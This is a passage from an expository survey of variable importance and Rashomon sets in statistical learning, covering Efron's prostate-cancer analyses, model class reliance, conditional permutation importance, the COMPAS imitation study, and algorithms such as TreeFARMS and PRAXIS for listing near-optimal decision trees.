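He also showed mathematically why prediction can succeed where attribution fails. In an idealized study, most genes are inactive, and each active gene shifts a patient's measurements by a small amount. A predictor can add up these weak signals, so the number of active genes need only grow with the square root of the number of inactive ones. Attribution requires separating each active gene from the noise individually, so the number of active genes must grow in proportion to the number of inactive ones. With 100 times as many inactive genes, prediction needs 10 times as many active ones, while attribution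 needs 100 times as many.

Efron also picked out genes with a traditional method, comparing patients and healthy men on one gene at a time. He found 29 genes with an estimated chance of 20% or less of being unrelated to the cancer. In this kind of test, a gene's result does not depend on which other genes are in a model, so having a substitute does not make a gene less likely to be picked. However, the test does not produce a predictor. When Efron used the lasso, a regression method that keeps only a few strong inputs, it misclassified 13 of the same 51 test cases.

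### Early and late cases

All these forests were accurate on test cases that Efron had chosen at random. He then trained a forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, keeping the same numbers of patients and healthy men in each half. This forest misclassified 12 men, an error rate of 24% instead of 2%. A boosting program's error rate rose from 4% to 28%.

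Efron suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men in numerical order and that their laboratory methods had changed slightly during the study. He had no direct proof, though one pattern in the data followed the numbering among the healthy men but not among the patients. Whatever the cause, he wrote that he would worry about recommending the original forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

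Efron illustrated the suspected problem by simulating 400 people who join a study one per day, alternating between a treatment and a control group, with measurements on 200 genes. Each gene has, on average, one 30-day episode during which it differs between the groups, in a random direction, and is pure noise the rest of the time. With randomly chosen test cases, a forest had an error of 19%, because it could learn from people who had joined within a few days of each test case. When it trained on the first 320 days and predicted the last 80, its error was about 45%, little better than guessing.

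No gene in this simulation has a lasting relationship with the treatment, yet the forest appeared fairly accurate on the random test set. Its importance scores would have ranked genes by chance associations that depended on timing. A model can therefore be accurate on a random test set without reliably describing the underlying process.

Efron conjectured that predictors built from many weak inputs are more vulnerable to such changes than traditional models with a few strong ones. For comparison, he used a logistic regression that predicted deaths among very sick newborns at an African facility. Its error rose only from 20% to 22% when he applied it to the following year's babies. But the two studies differ in too many ways to test the conjecture, and Hoadley's experience suggests the opposite. He had test samples from one, two and three years after the data he used to build the Fat Scorecard,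 and it outperformed a more traditional, thinner scorecard on all of them.

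## Measuring importance across all good models, from 2018

Hoadley argued in 2001 that any accurate model that depends on a variable has an equally accurate alternative that ignores it. Efron later tested this idea on one set of genes by deleting genes and growing new random forests. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed a more systematic test, which finds the least and the most that a model can depend on a given input while predicting about as well as the best model in its class.

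### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The analyst first chooses a model class F, a loss function L and a reference model f_ref, which sets the standard of accuracy. The reference might be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart for judging injuries in an emergency room, or a model fitted on separate data. The analyst also chooses a tolerance, ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's:

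R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

Model reliance measures how much a single model f depends on an input X₁:

MR(f) = (expected loss of f with X₁ scrambled) / (expected loss of f)

As in Breiman's permutation importance, scrambling gives each case the X₁ value of another case chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues average over all possible pairs of cases, whereas Breiman shuffled once. They also run the altered cases through the whole model instead of through separate trees, so their measure works for any kind of model. X₁ can also be a group of inputs that the analyst scrambles together.

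Model class reliance is the range of model reliance over the Rashomon set:

[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [min MR(f), max MR(f)] over all f in R(ε)

If the upper end is close to 1, no good model in the class depends much on the input, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies on it. Hoadley argued, in effect, that the lower end is 1 for every individual variable.

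Breiman had suggested dealing with competing models by combining them. Fisher and colleagues reply that the same problem may remain, because many different combinations may also fit about equally well.

### Two nearly interchangeable inputs

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and that Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Take the class of models

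f(X) = aX₁ + (2 − a)X₂

in which only a varies. The error of such a model is the noise plus (1 − a)(X₁ − X₂). Since X₁ − X₂ has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95, or 0.1, the expected squared error is

loss = 1 + 0.1(a − 1)²

The best model has a = 1 and a loss of 1. With that model as the reference and a tolerance of 0.1, the Rashomon set contains every model with a from 0 to 2. Scrambling X₁ changes the loss to 1.1 − 0.1a + 2a², and dividing this by the ordinary loss gives the model's reliance on X₁.

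| a | Loss | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.025 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1 | 8.1 |

A good model can make no use of X₁, or it can depend on X₁ so heavily that scrambling it multiplies the loss by eight. An analyst who reported only the best model would give X₁ a reliance of 3 and leave out this range. Reliance on the pair, however, hardly varies across good models. The data show that the two inputs together are essential, but provide little evidence of how important each one is.

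The range is so wide because the two inputs are correlated. If they were independent, the same tolerance would give a range of only 2.4 to 3.2. With a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the range for the correlated inputs is 1.9 to 4.4. More data would not narrow the range, because the tolerance is how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up. With unlimited data, the analyst would know that a = 1 is best, but a = 0 would still be within 10% of it.

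### Estimating the range from a sample

In practice the analyst knows only the losses in a sample. A model that belongs in the Rashomon set may do badly there by chance and drop out of the estimated set, which could make the estimated range too narrow. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by widening the tolerance and adding a margin. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

MCR₊(ε) ≤ (estimated MCR₊ with tolerance ε′) + Q, where ε′ = ε + 2B√(ln(3/δ)/(2n))

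Here n is the number of cases, and B is the largest possible gap between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case. Q is a margin for error in the reliance itself, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. If B is 1 and δ is 0.05, the extra tolerance is 0.17 with 300 cases and 0.05 with 3,000. A matching bound holds for the lower end of the range.

The estimated range can also be too wide, since a flexible class may contain models that rely heavily on X₁ and fit the sample only by luck. Fisher and colleagues also prove a bound for this problem, but it requires a limit on the complexity of the class. They admit that all these bounds are too loose to use as confidence intervals in practice. They use the bounds to justify the estimate, and get their intervals by repeating the calculation on bootstrap samples.

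The problem is harder when the true relationship lies outside the model class. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes that followed a curve, fitted straight-line models, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true function's reliance on each input. Under moderate curvature, intervals based on the whole Rashomon set remained reliable, while those based on one fitted model began to fail. Under stronger curvature both failed, and larger samples generally made this worse. The Rashomon intervals were more reliable under moderate curvature, but they were typically two to four times as wide.

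### Computing the range

An analyst can't check every model in an infinite class one by one. Fisher and colleagues instead turn the search into a series of fitting problems. Choose a weight γ and find h, the smallest value in the class of

γ × (ordinary loss) + (scrambled loss)

Every model's scrambled loss is then at least h − γ × (ordinary loss), so its reliance is at least h/(ordinary loss) − γ. If γ is 1, h is 3.3, and good models have an ordinary loss of at most 1.1, then every good model has a reliance of at least 3.3/1.1 − 1, or 2. Trying different values of γ tightens the bound. A similar search bounds the upper end, but it gives the scrambled loss a negative weight to find models that do well on the real data and badly on the scrambled data.

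For linear models with squared error, both losses are quadratic functions of the weights, and standard methods can find the minimum of any combination of them. The same approach works for kernel models, which predict from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases. These models can fit curves and interactions, but their predictions are still weighted sums, with one weight per reference case.

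Neural networks lack this structure. The method requires the lowest value in the whole class, or at least a guaranteed limit on it, and training a network guarantees neither. Fisher and colleagues therefore left networks as an open problem. An analyst can still search for accurate networks with unusually high or low reliance. Each one found shows that the estimated range is at least that wide, but such networks may exist even if the search finds none.

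### COMPAS scores in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. The program does not use race as an input, but critics feared that it relied on race through other, correlated inputs. Fisher and colleagues tried to work out how large that reliance could be by studying models that imitate the program's scores.

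Fisher and colleagues used public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, listed as African-American or Caucasian. The models predicted each defendant's COMPAS score for violent recidivism, not whether the person went on to reoffend. They divided the inputs into an "admissible" group (age, number of prior offenses, and whether the current charge was a felony) and an "inadmissible" group (race and sex). They used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel models and a tolerance of about 10% of the loss, and the other 2,873 to estimate the ranges.

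| Inputs | Reliance of reference model | Loss after refitting without them, relative to before | Model class reliance | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.87 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

A good imitation of COMPAS can ignore race and sex, and scrambling those two inputs raises a good imitation's loss by at most 56%. Every good imitation in the class relies on the three admissible inputs as a group. This limits Hoadley's argument, but it does not show that any one of the three is indispensable.

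To draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that their class of models includes a good imitation of COMPAS that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. Outsiders can't check this without the COMPAS formula. COMPAS also reproduces its own scores without error, so its ordinary loss is zero and calculating its model reliance would mean dividing by zero. The assumption therefore makes more sense as a claim about the average score that COMPAS gives to people who share the same five recorded characteristics.

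Fisher and colleagues raise a more serious objection to dividing the inputs into admissible and inadmissible ones. Arrest rates differ between racial groups in ways that may not match their rates of crime, so a record of prior offenses can partly stand in for race. If race affects the scores through that record, the analysis counts the effect as reliance on prior offenses. The ranges also describe averages over defendants, so they could hide large effects on some people's scores. The study is decent evidence that race and sex add little to a prediction of the COMPAS score once age, priors and the charge are known, but not that the scores are free of racial bias.

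### Cases that do not exist

Race and prior offenses are correlated in these records, and correlated inputs are a problem for any measure based on scrambling. If the inputs in the example with X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed, they differ by more than 1 in about 0.2% of real cases, but in 48% of cases after the analyst scrambles X₁. The models with a = 0 and a = 2 give similar predictions for real cases and very different ones for these artificial cases, which is why models with nearly the same loss can have such different reliance.

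Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex. The model then has to make predictions for pregnant men. These predictions depend on how the model extrapolates, and they affect the importance scores as much as its predictions for real people do.

To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear regressions ranked the inputs correctly because the simulated relationship was linear, so their predictions stayed accurate even where there were no data.

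A simpler simulation shows how forests go wrong. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was highly correlated with x₁, so there were almost no cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. A tree predicts for such a case by averaging the outcomes of training cases that reached the same end point. Depending on the tree's splits, both inputs may be high in those cases, or both may be low. The forest's predictions in the empty region therefore vary with x₂, and shuffling x₂ makes them worse, even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks' predictions in the empty region instead varied greatly from one network to another.

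Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had earlier traced the high scores of correlated inputs to two other causes. First, an input with no effect of its own can seem useful for a tree's first split if it is correlated with an influential input, especially when the influential input is not available for that split. Second, shuffling an input breaks its link to the other inputs as well as to the outcome, so a high score may reflect either link.

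They illustrate the difference with hospitals. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. Complications would get a high score for predicting deaths if the analyst shuffled them across all patients, but a low score if the analyst did so only among patients with similar illnesses.

### Scrambling within similar cases

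Strobl and colleagues turned this into a procedure for forests. To score an input in one tree, the analyst finds the other inputs correlated with it and collects the cut-offs the tree uses for them. These cut-offs divide the cases into cells. The analyst shuffles the input only within each cell, measures the loss of accuracy, and averages this loss over all the trees.

They tested the procedure on simulated data with 12 inputs, four of which were strongly correlated. Ordinary permutation importance greatly overrated the correlated inputs. With the new procedure, correlated and uncorrelated inputs with equally large effects got almost equal scores, although correlated inputs with little or no effect still scored somewhat too high. The change was smaller on real data that recorded which short protein fragments bind to a target. The highest-scoring of the 104 inputs stood out under both methods,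 and one input moved from 11th place to 7th.

Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of model reliance, which scrambles X₁ only among cases with the same values of the other inputs. In the two-input example, with normally distributed inputs, the conditional reliance on X₁ runs from 1 to about 1.35 over the same Rashomon set, instead of 1 to 8.1. Exact matches are rare when inputs take many values, so Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting X₁ from the other inputs and swapping only the residuals, the parts of X₁ that the prediction misses.

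Another option is to delete the input and refit the model. Hooker and Mentch prove that, in a linear regression, conditional scrambling raises the loss by about twice as much as deleting and refitting does. In the two-input example, the increases for the best model are 0.195 and 0.0975. Both methods avoid impossible cases, but they require fitting another model, either of the outcome or of how the inputs depend on each other. The later version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, states in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

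Conditional scrambling and deletion both make X₁ and X₂ look nearly useless when the analyst scores them one at a time, a weakness Breiman noticed in 2001. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated inputs in pairs and refitting the model.

Some researchers don't regard the high scores of correlated inputs as an error. Nicodemus and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, argue that whether the scores are a problem depends on the application. In genetics, a marker that is only near the relevant variant can help researchers locate it, so a high score for the marker is useful. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the choice between the two views as a matter of degree and let the analyst adjust a threshold to move the score toward either one.

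This is a fair reason to give an input credit for information it shares with others, but it doesn't justify judging a model by its predictions for impossible cases, such as pregnant men. An analyst who wants to count shared information can scramble the correlated inputs as a group, which keeps their values together and preserves the strongest correlations.

### A repair from 2026

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found that swapping residuals can still produce cases outside the data. Rudin, a co-author, had helped propose that method in 2018. To fix this, they convert each input to a normal distribution by the rank of its values, swap the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back. This keeps the new values within the range of the old ones. If the converted inputs are jointly normal, the altered cases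 also have the same distribution as the real ones.

They applied this to a well-known data set on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. One of their models, a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs, explained about 92% of the variation in prices on test data. Ordinary scrambling of one input, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the model's squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the scrambled model did far worse than predicting the average price everywhere. With the new method, the increase was 0.72, and property tax and access to highways replaced zoning as the most important inputs.

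Scores for a random forest on the same data barely changed. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict the absurd prices that a regression with products of inputs can. For a neural network, ordinary scrambling inflated the scores of the top two inputs, but they remained the top two.

Borgonovo and colleagues tried a second repair, which replaces an input with an artificial copy that imitates its correlations with the other inputs. This left the zoning variable's score at 54. Two methods with the same purpose gave scores of 0.72 and 54 for the same input in the same model, so an analyst should not treat either figure as settled.

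### Clouds of importance

Separate ranges for each input don't show how the inputs trade off. In the two-input example, the range is 1 to 8.1 for both X₁ and X₂, and the ranges alone don't rule out a good model that ignores both. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, capture the trade-off by treating each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each input. The set of these points is the variable importance cloud. In the two-input example, the cloud is a curve that falls from (1, 8.1) through (3, 3) to (8.1, 1), so a good model that relies less on one input has to rely more on the other.

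When there are many inputs, Dong and Rudin plot the cloud two inputs at a time. A downward slope suggests that the inputs can replace each other, and an upward slope suggests that one matters only when the other does. For linear models with uncorrelated inputs, they prove that the cloud is an ellipsoid centered on the best model. When inputs are correlated, the cloud has other shapes. They still approximate it with an ellipsoid, but the approximation is accurate only if the Rashomon set is small or the correlations are weak. These are also the cases where good models differ least.

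Other researchers have extended the range to kinds of model that Fisher and colleagues did not cover. Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020) developed a method for random forests in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*. According to a review published by NeurIPS (2020), its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the data, and it beat competing measures on simulated data with known importances. One referee nevertheless recommended rejection. The method is an approximation meant to save time, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) agreed that Smith and colleagues should have compared it with retraining many forests. For single decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) explains that the ends of the range are hard to find without a list of all the good trees.

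### When the set of good models is unstable

Even after a computer lists all the good models for a data set, an analyst can draw a conclusion from them that a slightly different data set would overturn. Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, took different bootstrap samples of the same data and computed the range of one variable's importance across the good models, with 0 meaning no importance. On one sample the range was −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on the variable, but on another it was 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them did. Breiman had found the same instability in single trees.

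Donnelly and colleagues respond by combining the two kinds of variation. They draw many bootstrap samples, find the Rashomon set for each, and record what share of its models give the variable an importance below each possible value. They then average these shares over the samples. Suppose that 40 of the 100 good models for one sample give a variable an importance below 0.1, and that none of the 10 good models for another sample do. The average share is 20%. Repeating this for every value produces a distribution of the variable's importance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the result as much more stable than ordinary scores and says the method works with almost any measure of importance.

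Reporting proportions makes the results more stable, because one unusual model can move the end of a range but hardly affects a proportion calculated from thousands of models. But a proportion of models is not the probability that the variable matters. Every model in a Rashomon set counts equally, so a variable will look more important if the model class offers many slightly different ways to use it. Any fault in the underlying measure also carries over to the distribution. For example, if the analyst scores each model by ordinary scrambling, averaging over thousands of models does not remove the impossible cases that scrambling creates.

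## Computing and measuring the set of good models, 2019 to 2026

To measure importance across all good models, an analyst needs to find those models. Until 2022, nobody could list them all for a class as flexible as decision trees. Researchers first studied the size of the Rashomon set, because a large set might include a model simple enough for a person to read. Such a model would count against Breiman's view that simplicity and accuracy conflict.

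### The Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, defined the Rashomon ratio as the share of a model class that lies in the Rashomon set:

Rashomon ratio = (size of the Rashomon set) / (size of the model class)

If a class contains a million trees and 200 of them are within the tolerance, the ratio is 0.02%. For models with continuous weights, "size" means the volume that the possible weights fill. Semenova and colleagues compare each model's training loss with that of the best model in the class, whereas Fisher and colleagues used expected loss and allowed any reference model.

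Counting models can mislead because models with different weights may make the same predictions, as happens when two inputs are always equal. Semenova and colleagues therefore also defined a pattern Rashomon ratio, which is based on the number of distinct lists of predictions that models make for the training cases.

### From many good models to a simple one

If a small class of simple models were a random sample of a large class of complex ones, a large Rashomon ratio would make it likely that at least one of the simple models is good. For example, if 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 has about a 99.5% chance of including a good one.

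Real simple models are not a random sample, but Semenova and colleagues assume they are in order to represent simple models spread fairly evenly among the complex ones. Even the large ratios they measured were only about 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰, far below 1%. At 10⁻³⁹, the sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models. The calculation shows why a larger ratio helps but gives no usable guarantee.

Another of their theorems replaces random sampling with the assumptions that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss. Suppose that moving from a complex model to its simple neighbor adds at most 0.01 to the loss, and that the tolerance is 0.05. Then every complex model whose loss is within 0.04 of the best has a simple neighbor in the Rashomon set. If 50 of these complex models are far enough apart, they have 50 different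 simple neighbors.

The assumption about neighbors guarantees that a good simple model exists. Because the assumption also applies to the best complex model, there must be a simple model within 0.01 of the lowest loss even if the Rashomon set is small. A larger set increases the number of good simple models, which makes one easier to find.

Whether simple models come that close depends on the problem. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about approximating a smooth function with one that is constant on each of N pieces, such as a decision tree. The upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many pieces, and a tree that large is no longer simple. A small tree may still do well on a particular data set, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

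### Tests on 38 data sets

Semenova and colleagues looked for the predicted link in 38 public data sets. They fitted logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines to each. They then estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees with seven levels of questions, as a stand-in for all five kinds of model together, using a tolerance of 5 percentage points of error.

On the data sets with the largest ratios, the five methods had training accuracies within about 5 points of each other, and each method's test accuracy was also within about 5 points of its training accuracy. None of the 38 data sets had both a large ratio and clearly different performance. But the methods also performed alike on some data sets with small ratios. Semenova and colleagues suggest that they may have measured those ratios inaccurately, since correlated inputs can make the ratio look too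 small. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test.

They recommend running several standard methods first and searching for a simple model if the results are similar. Similar results reasonably suggest that a simple model will be accurate enough, but the only way to be sure is to fit one.

Semenova and colleagues also made the class more complex on the same data sets by increasing the depth of the trees from one level to seven. Typically, the lowest training error fell at first while the ratio hardly changed, and then the error leveled off while the ratio dropped steeply. All 38 data sets followed at least part of this pattern. Beyond the turning point, extra questions add mostly bad trees, and the depth at that point was often a good choice.

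### Why noisy data favor simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proposed a reason why ratios are often large in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields are noisy. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on finding a job, for example. The explanation has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. Take a model that is wrong 10% of the time. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, it will be wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
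2. Training error becomes a worse guide to true error. The main term in the paper's bound on the gap between them is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest such variance among the good models and n is the number of cases. An increase in σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this term by about 46%.
3. An analyst who uses cross-validation notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because added complexity creates bad models faster than good ones.

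Semenova and colleagues tested the third step on four data sets. As they flipped more labels, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. For the fourth step, they computed ratios on 19 data sets, using trees with one to seven levels or linear models with one to four inputs, and found that the ratios fell as the models grew more complex. They also proved this for trees, assuming that every end point of a good tree correctly classifies a clear majority of its cases and that some inputs are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves.

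The ratio can rise without any increase in the number of good models, because the analyst has also shrunk the class. Semenova and colleagues therefore kept the class fixed at trees with up to four levels and flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets. On average, the numbers of good trees and distinct prediction patterns both rose. On most data sets, the patterns also disagreed about more cases.

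Part of the reason is that an accurate model leaves its rivals little room to differ. If e is the lowest error in the class and θ the tolerance, the average share of cases on which two good patterns disagree is at most

2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

With a tolerance of 0.01, this limit is 13% when the best model has an error of 5%, and 45% when it has an error of 30%. Noise raises the limit, but Semenova and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so they haven't proved that disagreement must rise.

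The advantage of simple models also depends on the amount of data. With 100 times as many cases, the main term in the bound falls to a tenth, and a more complex class may become worthwhile again. Noise is therefore a good reason to try a simple model, especially when data are limited, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular kind of simple model will be accurate enough.

### Listing every good tree

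According to *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees with four levels of questions about 20 yes-or-no inputs. No computer could check them one at a time. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* introduced TreeFARMS, a program that finds every good tree by proving that most of the others can't be good.

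TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each end point, much as CART does when pruning. If λ is 0.01, a tree with five end points and an error of 20% scores 0.25. If this is the best score and the tolerance is 10%, the Rashomon set contains every tree that scores 0.275 or less.

TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece and marks some end points as final. Suppose a partial tree has four end points, and the final ones already misclassify 24% of cases. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, its score would be at least 0.28, which is 0.24 for the errors plus 0.04 for the four end points. TreeFARMS can therefore discard this partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It can discard still more by counting unavoidable mistakes. If three patients have identical inputs and only one died, any tree will be wrong about at least one of the three.

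On Monk2, a small test problem, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a program that samples trees at random in proportion to their plausibility found 488 distinct trees. Random forests, CART and a program that finds the single best tree, each run on many subsets of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees these other methods found were not good enough to be in the Rashomon set. On the COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the set contained about 10¹² trees. That is too many to store individually, but TreeFARMS can draw random samples from a compressed version of the set.

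The paper also proves a theorem that makes Breiman's link between instability and near ties precise. If an analyst removes a share k of the cases, the best tree for the remaining data always has a score on the full data within a fraction 2k/(best score) of the best score. If the best score is 0.25, removing 1% of the cases can change which tree is best, but the new tree's score on the full data must be within 8% of the old tree's.

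### An ellipsoid of additive models

An additive model, such as Hoadley's credit scorecard, gives each input its own score and adds up the scores. Its weights can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many good models. An analyst can't list them all but can describe the region that their weights fill.

That region has an exact shape in ridge regression. Let ŵ be the best weights, X the table of inputs, I the identity matrix and C the strength of the penalty on large weights. Semenova and colleagues show that weights w are within a tolerance θ of the best loss when

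(w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + CI)(w − ŵ) ≤ θ

This describes an ellipsoid centered on ŵ that is longest in the directions where changing the weights affects the predictions least. If two inputs are strongly correlated, for example, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions, so the ellipsoid extends far in that direction.

For additive models that predict categories, the loss has a similar shape near its minimum, so an ellipsoid can approximate the set of good models. Zhong and colleagues built on this idea in 2023. Their algorithm, as Heile and colleagues describe it, samples models from around a convex region centered on the best weights. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports that the algorithm takes minutes on most problems of reasonable size. An analyst can then search for a good model that meets another requirement, for example that its risk score never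 falls as the number of late payments rises.

### Faster searches for trees

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory when there are many inputs. SORTeD, a more recent program, also finds the exact set and lists the trees from best to worst. It saves memory by storing the questions that lead to each group of cases instead of a list of the cases in it. RESPLIT, from 2025, finds an approximate set by solving smaller parts of the problem exactly and combining the results with quick rules.

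Heile and colleagues developed PRAXIS, which approximates the set in another way:

1. Consider every possible question at the current branch.
2. For each question, use a fast method to grow one fairly good tree on each side.
3. Drop the question if the two trees' combined score exceeds the budget, which starts as the highest score allowed in the Rashomon set.
4. Otherwise, search each side for more trees, using what the other side leaves of the budget. If one side turns up a better tree, give the savings to the other side and search it again.

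Every tree PRAXIS returns is within the budget, but the program can miss good trees if the fast method does badly on some group of cases. Heile and colleagues compared the four programs using trees of up to five levels, a λ of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. They stopped any run that needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
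|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 49 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Helena | 65,196 | 156 | 38 seconds | 100 seconds | 9 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | not finished | 34 hours | 43 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | not finished | not finished | not finished | 40 minutes |

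Heile and colleagues checked PRAXIS against exact lists of the Rashomon set on 22 data sets and found that it missed very little. With λ at 0.02, average recall, the share of the true set that the program found, was 1.000 on 20 data sets and at least 0.994 on the other two. With λ at 0.005, which allows larger trees, the lowest average was 0.984. Recall is unknown on problems like Higgs, where no exact method finishes.

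Other hard search problems have seen similar gains. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite estimates that leading general-purpose solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. They still consider scale an important obstacle.

### Sampling neural networks

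None of these methods carries over to neural networks. Once TreeFARMS marks an end point as final, the mistakes at that end point can't change, but changing a single weight in a network can alter the predictions for every case. A network's loss also has many separate minima, so one ellipsoid can't describe all the good networks. Researchers instead train many networks and keep those whose accuracy is close to the best among them.

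Apicella and colleagues did this with their pools of 100 networks. They trained small networks on three tabular data sets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and a larger network, ResNet-20, on two image data sets. They used tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. In each pool, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training cases, the dropout (which switches off random units during training), or all three.

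Fewer networks counted as good when accuracy varied more widely. On the spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was typically about 1.7 points when the starting weights varied and about 1 point when only the dropout varied, so fewer of the networks with different starting weights came close to the best. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, almost all 100 networks counted as good even at small tolerances.

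The share of test images on which at least two good networks disagreed reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, but was usually below 20% on the clothing images. The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong about 14% of the time, so a typical pair could disagree on at most about 28% of the images. The 50% figure is higher because it includes every image on which even one network differed from the rest.

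On tabular data, networks that gave the same answer but had different starting weights generally shared fewer of their highest-scoring inputs than networks that differed only in dropout or in the order of the cases. The contrast was weaker for images. Because the study used different networks for tables and images, it can't show whether the type of data or the type of network made the contrast weaker.

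A pool of 100 was large enough to give a fairly stable estimate of how often a training run produces a good network. But the pool contains only networks that this training procedure tends to reach. On Monk2, where TreeFARMS provided the complete list, the methods that collected trees from repeated runs missed nearly all the good trees. Samples of networks may be just as incomplete, and there is no full list to compare them with. The pools are useful for predicting the result of retraining a network, but not for finding the most extreme good network.

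### Does accuracy require complexity?

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues that Breiman's conflict between simplicity and accuracy doesn't arise for most noisy tabular data. Its main example is a set of credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explaining complex models. The task is to use 23 facts about a borrower to predict whether they will default on a loan.

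| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| Single tree with seven end points | about 72% |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | 72.3% |

The accuracies of the first five models varied by about 2 points from one test set to another, so most of the differences in accuracy mean little. The last three models in the table are simple enough to read. Modern programs found the single tree in about eight seconds and the 11-input model in about three. Breiman had given forests an A+ for prediction and single trees a B, but here the forest has the lowest accuracy. The good models also relied on different inputs. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit the borrower was using raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but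 did not change the two-layer model's loss.

Breiman's results fit this argument fairly well. On the diabetes data, where the best available methods had errors above 20%, a forest's error was only 1.1 percentage points lower than a single CART tree's. On the printed letters, where the image nearly determines the letter, the difference was 9.1 points.

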